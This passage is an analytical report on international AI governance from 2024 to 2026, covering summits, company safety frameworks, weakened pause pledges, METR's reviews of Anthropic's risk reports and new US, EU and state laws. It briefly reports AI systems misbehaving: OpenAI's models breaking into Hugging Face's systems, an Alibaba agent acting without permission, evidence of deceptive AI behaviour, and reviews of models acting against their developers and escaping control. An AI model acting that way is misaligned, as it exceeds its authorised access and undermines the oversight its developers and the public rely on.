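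When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024, it described its members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". In December 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It works on how to test models well, and its members present this largely as a way to build trust so that more people will use AI. "Trust in AI isn't a choice – it's a necessity," said Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, in the UK Government's announcement.

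The network has produced useful work under its narrower remit. It finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI. The guide explains to independent testers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model and keep proper records. Members have also published their own advice. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model. Canada's advises testers to publish as much as they can but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or get around a model's safeguards.

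France's institute recommends that testers with limited resources first ask which decision a test will inform, and what result would change it. This is good advice but hard to follow when nobody has said how much risk is too much. A careful test can show that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, but the government may still have no agreed basis for telling the developer to stop. But governments need comparable tests before they can set a shared threshold, so the network may be working in a sensible order.

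### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

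The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full one in 2027. The preliminary report covers far more than frontier risk, including farming, education, human rights and child safety. According to the report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. The panel also warns of the evidence dilemma described in Bengio's other report.

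The United Nations (2026) announcement of the report quoted Bengio as saying that there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or in the hands of malicious users. A UN document thus repeated the warning from Bletchley, but as the statement of a scientist, which no government had to endorse. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

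Five days later the Global Dialogue met in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Its themes were AI's opportunities, the divide between countries with and without AI, safety, and human rights. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set out four priorities, which the research organisation IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

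The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's Roberto Viola called for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. At a Brookings event later that month, several experts saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found its discussions abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

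### The G7 at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. For the first time, they held a working session with the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the G7 Research Group, they discussed access to frontier models and cooperation against AI threats to cybersecurity and national security.

The week before, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but criticised the ban as "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. In a joint statement, they also promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and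 asked officials to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

The G7 governments took dangerous capabilities seriously again, but unlike at Bletchley, the immediate dispute was over which countries could use the models that had them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an "international forum" where countries could draw up limits on AI, and said safety should not be left to technology companies. The leaders' texts did not mention the G7's code of conduct for developers or the rest of the Hiroshima Process, although officials had updated its reporting system only a month earlier.

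### China's action plan and its new organisation

China made its own proposals at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan has 13 points, most of them about infrastructure, open data, technical standards and help for developing countries. On safety, it calls for risk testing, different rules for different levels of risk, and ways to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. Like Xi's 2023 initiative, it supports a central role for the United Nations. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies later that year.

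On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The agreement is a treaty, and the organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). A treaty is a stronger legal form than any of the summit declarations, but one that establishes an organisation need not limit what anyone does with AI.

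The experts at the Brookings event described the organisation as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and noted that no Western country had joined. They also said that few African countries had, which is hard to reconcile with AsiaOne's count of ten. Some thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Others worried that AI governance would be split into two camps by the new organisation and Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and other AI supplies that India joined during the New Delhi summit.

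Beijing has not presented its organisation as a replacement for the UN. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in September 2026 that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

### Was safety dropped, or did the summits catch up with most countries?

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote after Paris that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. Campos and Touzet called the summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide. The texts support these criticisms. In May 2024, governments named biological weapons and models that escape oversight as risks. Less than two years later, a much larger group adopted a declaration that does not contain the word "safety".

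Others think the earlier summits were the anomaly. A commentary published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, calls Paris a success that rebalanced the debate about AI's risks. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) says that India "widened the lens" to include development and practical uses. The best evidence for this view comes from the consultations before the Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government whose researchers cannot get enough computing power has good reason to put that problem ahead of the risks from frontier models built abroad.

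This explains New Delhi better than it explains Paris. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all adopted the Seoul ministerial statement, which combined warnings about severe risk with promises to share AI's benefits, so they evidently did not see safety as an obstacle to development. In Paris, severe risk probably disappeared mainly because the hosts wanted investment and, if The Times was right, Washington objected to part of the subject. The wishes of poorer countries seem to have mattered less.

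There are two main suggestions for bringing the subject back. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) recommends that the summits keep advanced AI as their core subject and perhaps divide into two tracks. Campos and Touzet favour a similar split, with one track for frontier risk and another for AI in the public interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks forcing everything into the same summit would be a mistake because it would produce watered-down texts on every subject. He prefers a separate process on the security of the most advanced models, starting with joint testing by Britain and the United States and later including other countries. He argues that Washington would accept this more easily because it would not require broad regulation.

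Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that a major security incident might persuade governments to take the risks more seriously. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the summit series had no process for discussing it. At the Brookings event that month, one participant said the breach made it more alarming that outsiders know so little about how companies manage risks internally.

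## Whether the companies kept their commitments, 2024 to 2026

Most of the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments published a safety framework, which was the easiest promise to check. Twelve of the 20 had one by March 2025, just after the deadline, and the same twelve had one in December. There is much less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. Four of the leading developers have weakened their promises to hold back a dangerous model.

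### Who published a safety framework

Only four companies had a framework when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* came out in September 2024. Six months later, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, included twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. The eight additions are the best evidence that the Seoul commitments changed what companies did, though some companies were probably also preparing for European law.

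01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu published no framework. IBM summarized its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on the user's device. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts all eight as having broken their promise. That is a little harsh on 01.AI and MiniMax, which joined three days before the deadline, but neither had a framework on METR's list ten months later.

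The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026. The institute did not check the other six.

### Grades for the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded the 16 companies that made those earlier commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models and whether it limits access to model weights to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by the end of 2024, so leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

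The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A company may have scored zero because it took no action or because it didn't disclose what it had done. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Some of the eleven companies also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. Wang and colleagues accept these points but argue that most companies could reveal more without harming their own interests.

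Some questions were also easy to pass, such as whether the company "advances AI safety research". The percentages therefore measure openness more than conduct. They cannot show that a company acted because of its promise, since the company might have run the same tests anyway. The researchers suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies should report what they have done to carry it out.

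They also point out a change in which models the promises covered, which few people noticed at the time. The first seven companies' promises covered models more powerful than the industry frontier. For the eight that joined in September 2023, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Without this change, a company well behind OpenAI could have signed without ever releasing a model that the commitments covered.

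### What the frameworks contain

In a study last updated in December 2025, METR compares the companies' frameworks without grading them. The companies broadly agree that they should test models during training, before release and after it, arrange some internal and external oversight, and revise their policies from time to time. METR also found large differences. Nvidia and Cohere consider risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely much more than the others on benchmark scores.

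In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practice of all twelve |
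|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best-scoring framework on each point would score 54% overall, three times the median. This strongly suggests that better frameworks are possible, because some company has already written each of the passages needed. The gap is widest in governance, even though companies can borrow from older industries there. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and most scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk.

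Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used terms like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

These scores do not measure how well the companies kept their Seoul commitments. For example, a company could satisfy the Seoul text without an internal auditor but lose marks from SaferAI for not having one. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also graded only what companies had written down, so a company could score well with an excellent policy that it did not follow.

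None of these three organisations has graded the frameworks against the eight Seoul commitments. A rough comparison is possible for five signatories, because the Future of Life Institute collected the relevant passages from their frameworks.

All five companies have set thresholds of some kind, as commitment II requires, but they disagree about what counts as severe. OpenAI sets the level at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets it at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the framework it wrote to comply with new laws, but its main policy reserves "catastrophic" for far worse events, such as threats to human existence. Google DeepMind and Meta give no figures.

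Under commitment VI, companies must assign responsibility for these decisions. At Anthropic, a designated officer decides together with the chief executive. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes, and xAI's framework does not name a decision-maker.

The testing is also weaker than a reader of the Seoul text might expect. The institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it examined. Such a trial compares people with and without access to a model. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff had used the model widely for some time.

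### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader than the other studies, covering nine companies and 37 indicators, from benchmark results to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, among them Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Five of the nine companies answered a questionnaire. The table shows some of the results.

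| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Has a framework | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F | D | F |
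| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | F |

The index is more current than the academic studies and covers what companies do as well as what they write. But its grades are expert opinion, not measurements. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

The institute is also a campaigner, and two of the indicators reflect its own interests. One records whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and the other records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. They are only two of 37 indicators, so they probably did not change the ranking much.

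### Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's draft

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports a model's abilities and safety test results. Google published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments.

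Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks. It had said in the spring that the March release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available.

Google has a case if the commitments are read literally. In Seoul, companies promised to be open about how they carry out their commitments, but not to publish a report on the day of release, and the White House commitments also set no deadline. Google's argument that the release was "experimental" is much weaker, because the public could already use the model, and a developer could delay any report indefinitely by calling the release experimental. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public has access to it, which would rule out that argument.

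The xAI case is clearer. The company met the February 2025 deadline with a draft that applied only to future models, and it promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date, released its Grok 4 model in July and published the finished framework on 20 August. So for half a year, one of the twelve frameworks did not apply to any model that people were using.

In the final version, xAI set numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. Outsiders can check these more easily than most companies' thresholds, but xAI did not connect them to any decision. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called them "effectively non-binding" because xAI has no procedure for what happens to a release if a model fails. The thresholds satisfy part of commitment II but very little of commitment IV, under which a company explains what it will do when a model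 reaches a threshold. xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire in 2026, though it had answered it for every earlier edition.

### How the promises to pause changed

The most important changes are to the companies' pledges to pause unilaterally if a model comes close to a red line. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these pledges.

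Anthropic's change drew the most criticism because its policy had been the model for others. Since 2023 it had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In early 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. The policy now recommends that all developers be able to make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals or small groups much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The standard Anthropic promises to meet by itself is less ambitious.

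Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by comparing its models' abilities and safeguards with those of its competitors. If that comparison is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, must approve the decision.

Anthropic argues in its defence that a careful company stopping alone would not make the world safer, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic could not have tested it without giving up its place at the frontier. But it applied equally in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic made its promises, and the Seoul text contains no exception for it.

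OpenAI had added a similar clause in April 2025. It says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not increase the overall risk of severe harm, then announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are OpenAI's answer to the charge that it would lower its safeguards to match its rivals'.

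They slow that process but may not stop it. Suppose one company releases a model with weak protection against misuse. A second could lower its own protection to slightly above that level and say, correctly, that it had added little to the danger. A third could then cite both as precedent. Each step would seem to add little risk, but the total would keep rising. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that judging risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

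The institute's reviewers say that in April 2026 Google DeepMind released a version of its framework that in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions, and that Meta also retreated in its new framework that month. Neither company seems to have answered this criticism directly. The institute also records that Meta has carried out most of its framework's policies and that Google is still carrying out its own, though it apparently relies on the companies' word for this.

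Commenting on the results, Russell said companies are "planning to release [new systems] even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That claim goes further than OpenAI's text, which still rules out a release that raises the overall risk. It describes Anthropic's text more accurately, because the word "consider" commits the company to nothing in particular.

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three said this would require several leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. They did not define what would start a pause or who would end it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting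 replacement.

Some of these changes fit the Seoul commitments better than others. Companies may raise a threshold if they publish the new one and their reasons, so a clause like OpenAI's is probably allowed. But under Commitment IV, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. A policy under which a company would only consider stopping is hard to reconcile with that promise.

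### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Most of the evidence so far comes from what companies publish about themselves. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look beyond its published material, which makes that case the best test of whether an outsider can check a company's safety claims.

Under its revised policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first report, from February, that covered the danger of AI models automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic agreed to revise the public version. In a wider trial, METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

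The second report, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covers February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, points out that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or filters, that screen for chemical and biological dangers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. A framework can require a safeguard that is not fully working, and the public will learn of the fault only if the company finds and discloses it.

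On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

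Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, even though Anthropic publishes more than almost any other developer.

METR's access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for that on this occasion, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is not fully independent.

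The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may say so if a redaction affects its findings.

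METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought it "plausible" that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised that threshold since the February report, which makes the reports harder to compare.

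Critics doubt that METR can do this job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's powers at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, and an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

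These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they do not justify dismissing its reviews, in which it publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points. METR can embarrass a company and sometimes persuade it to correct a document, but it cannot order the company to delay a model.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A bank's auditor can compare the accounts with agreed rules, but METR had to judge whether Anthropic's argument was convincing, and another careful reader might judge it differently.

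### The Chinese companies' own commitments

DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, and the text was last updated in July 2025. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are also signatories, and Z.ai has made the Seoul commitments as well.

The first Chinese commitment is for companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout a system's development and use. This is the closest the text comes to setting a threshold. Under other, more practical commitments, companies are to encrypt operational data, control who can see it, deal with attempts to poison training data, and regularly simulate attacks on their own infrastructure.

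Outsiders know little about whether Chinese companies keep their commitments. The companies report mostly to their regulators, and much of the available evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute. It found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The lack of one breaks the commitment Z.ai made at Seoul, but does not clearly break any that DeepSeek or Alibaba has made. One reviewer dismissed the Chinese commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

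The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law so that they would not mark companies down just for working under a different system. They still thought Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. One reviewer described leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Z.ai has not written the policy it promised in Seoul, but it was the only Chinese company to answer the questionnaire, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, has signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

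Reviewers found that Alibaba Cloud's products did better than expected on safety benchmarks and that the company was more open than its peers about signs of misalignment. They also thought it responded properly when one of its AI agents acted without permission.

### Publishing a framework and being bound by it

Alibaba Cloud has no framework and received a C- for current harms. xAI has one and received an F, partly because people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including minors. The comparison is slightly unfair because a framework for catastrophic risks was never meant to prevent that, but it does show that whether a company has a framework is a poor guide to its conduct.

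Few of the published frameworks would prevent a company from doing something it wanted to do. Most companies write that they "may consider" a serious step such as a pause, or will take it "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues point out that this wording leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word. Anthropic would still be following its policy if it considered a pause and decided against it, and OpenAI's policy allows its leaders to overrule their safety group.

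A company can also rewrite its framework when the commitments become inconvenient. The Seoul text allows revisions if the company explains them, and a good framework needs to change as researchers learn more. But Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened a commitment without a clear justification. Without a change log, readers have to compare the two versions line by line to notice such revisions.

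Some laws now penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. California's law sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but a company can avoid it by first lowering the standard in its framework.

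## From voluntary commitments to laws and technical standards, 2025 to 2026

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have written several of the companies' promises into law. In the EU and California, the largest developers must now have a safety framework and report serious incidents. But the law only partly requires them to keep the main promise made in Seoul, to hold back a model whose risks stay above a threshold. The US federal government still relies on voluntary cooperation, under a framework it has not published. China requires tests before release, but mostly for other things.

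### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a comparison of the new rules by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

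The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the code or in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter closely resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk (commitment II). Under the code, they must set criteria in advance for accepting risks, covering at least CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds (commitment IV). The code similarly allows them to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

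The company still makes the judgement, but must now explain it to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for more information. Under the code, outside evaluators should also test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. In Seoul, companies only had to say "how, if at all" outsiders were involved.

The code requires less publication than the Seoul text. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office and publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral, which broke its Seoul commitment by not publishing a framework, also signed the code and may have sent a framework to the AI Office.

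### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. This requirement corresponds to commitment II. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

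SB 53 has no equivalent of commitment IV. It requires a company to explain how it uses its assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but it does not require the company to withhold the model because of any particular result. If the company's own framework commits it to withholding a model, however, the company must comply.

The law also sets a deadline for reports on new models, which the White House commitments of 2023 did not. A developer must now publish the report by the time it releases the model. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model, a delay that would probably now break the law.

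The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was closer to the promise to hold back dangerous models than anything in California's law, SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text closer to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

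| Rule | Models covered | Largest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53, California | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
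| RAISE Act, New York | Above 10²⁶ operations, large companies | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Latham & Watkins note that Illinois legislators have also passed a bill, SB 315, with the same 10²⁶ limit.

### Did these laws come from Seoul?

The AI Act did not draw on the Seoul commitments, since EU governments gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies announced them. The code of practice came later, and the Act required its drafters to take account of "international approaches". The code's sequence of framework, thresholds and decision is so close to the Seoul text that some influence is very likely. But both also drew on policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, so the resemblance alone does not show how much of the code came from Seoul.

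The link between voluntary practice and law is better documented in California. In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators wrote that major developers had already made safety frameworks a voluntary industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law therefore builds on voluntary practice, which the Seoul commitments had helped to spread. The link between New York's law and California's is just as clear, since Hochul presented the RAISE Act as building on SB 53.

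The duty to report incidents has no real precedent in the companies' White House or Seoul commitments, neither of which required a company to tell a government when something had gone wrong.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. He had called off the signing of an earlier version in May. That draft would have let companies give the government access to their models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The final order cut this to 30 days.

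The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers only cyber risks. Officials are to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cyber defence, decides which models qualify. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, the two dangers that ministers singled out in Seoul.

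A developer can then choose to ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help select "trusted partners" who will get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Latham & Watkins point out that the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners. Many press accounts instead count them up to the public release, which comes later. If a company plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public.

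The order does not authorize any mandatory licence or permit for new models. It resembles the testing statement from Bletchley but does not mention any summit or earlier commitment, so the similarity is not evidence that the order was based on that statement.

Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, warned that a developer may not learn why its model is covered and will find the decision hard to challenge, because the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for replying. The firm also thought that putting the NSA in charge, instead of a civilian body such as the Commerce Department, would make the process work more like an intelligence operation than public rulemaking. CyberScoop reported that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, praised the NSA's role in classified testing but criticized the administration for discovering so late that new models needed federal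 scrutiny.

### The framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia at the White House on 4 August. The administration then decided not to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported.

Outsiders know about the framework only from people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, the company's employees have limited access, and detailed logs record who uses the models. Several officials from across the administration conduct the review, rather than a single agency. The government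 wants models that are nearly ready for release, so it may learn little about dangers that arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally.

A later article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), reports that even the companies inside the process are essentially relying on memory. It adds that the framework has no process for them to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

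The order made the cyber tests and the threshold secret, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Critics on both the left and right objected to the White House's decision not to release its AI model evaluation framework publicly. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the big companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Semafor reported industry concern that companies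 might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories included the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and procedures. They argued that Congress could not write good laws on frontier AI without knowing what the administration was already doing. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

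The letter sensibly distinguishes between publishing tests and publishing review procedures. A published cyber test might help a developer train its model to pass, or show attackers which models are worth stealing. Knowing who does the review or how a company can appeal seems less useful to an attacker.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a different complaint, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He had some reason to say this, even though the scheme was voluntary. In June, the government had effectively taken Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, and it allowed them back after working with the company on security. A developer that saw this may not feel free to refuse a review.

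Chinese developers have less to fear from Trump's AI framework. A source told Axios that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The framework also leaves out open models, the kind that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot release. Nolan says these models worry Washington most.

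### The FRONTIER bill

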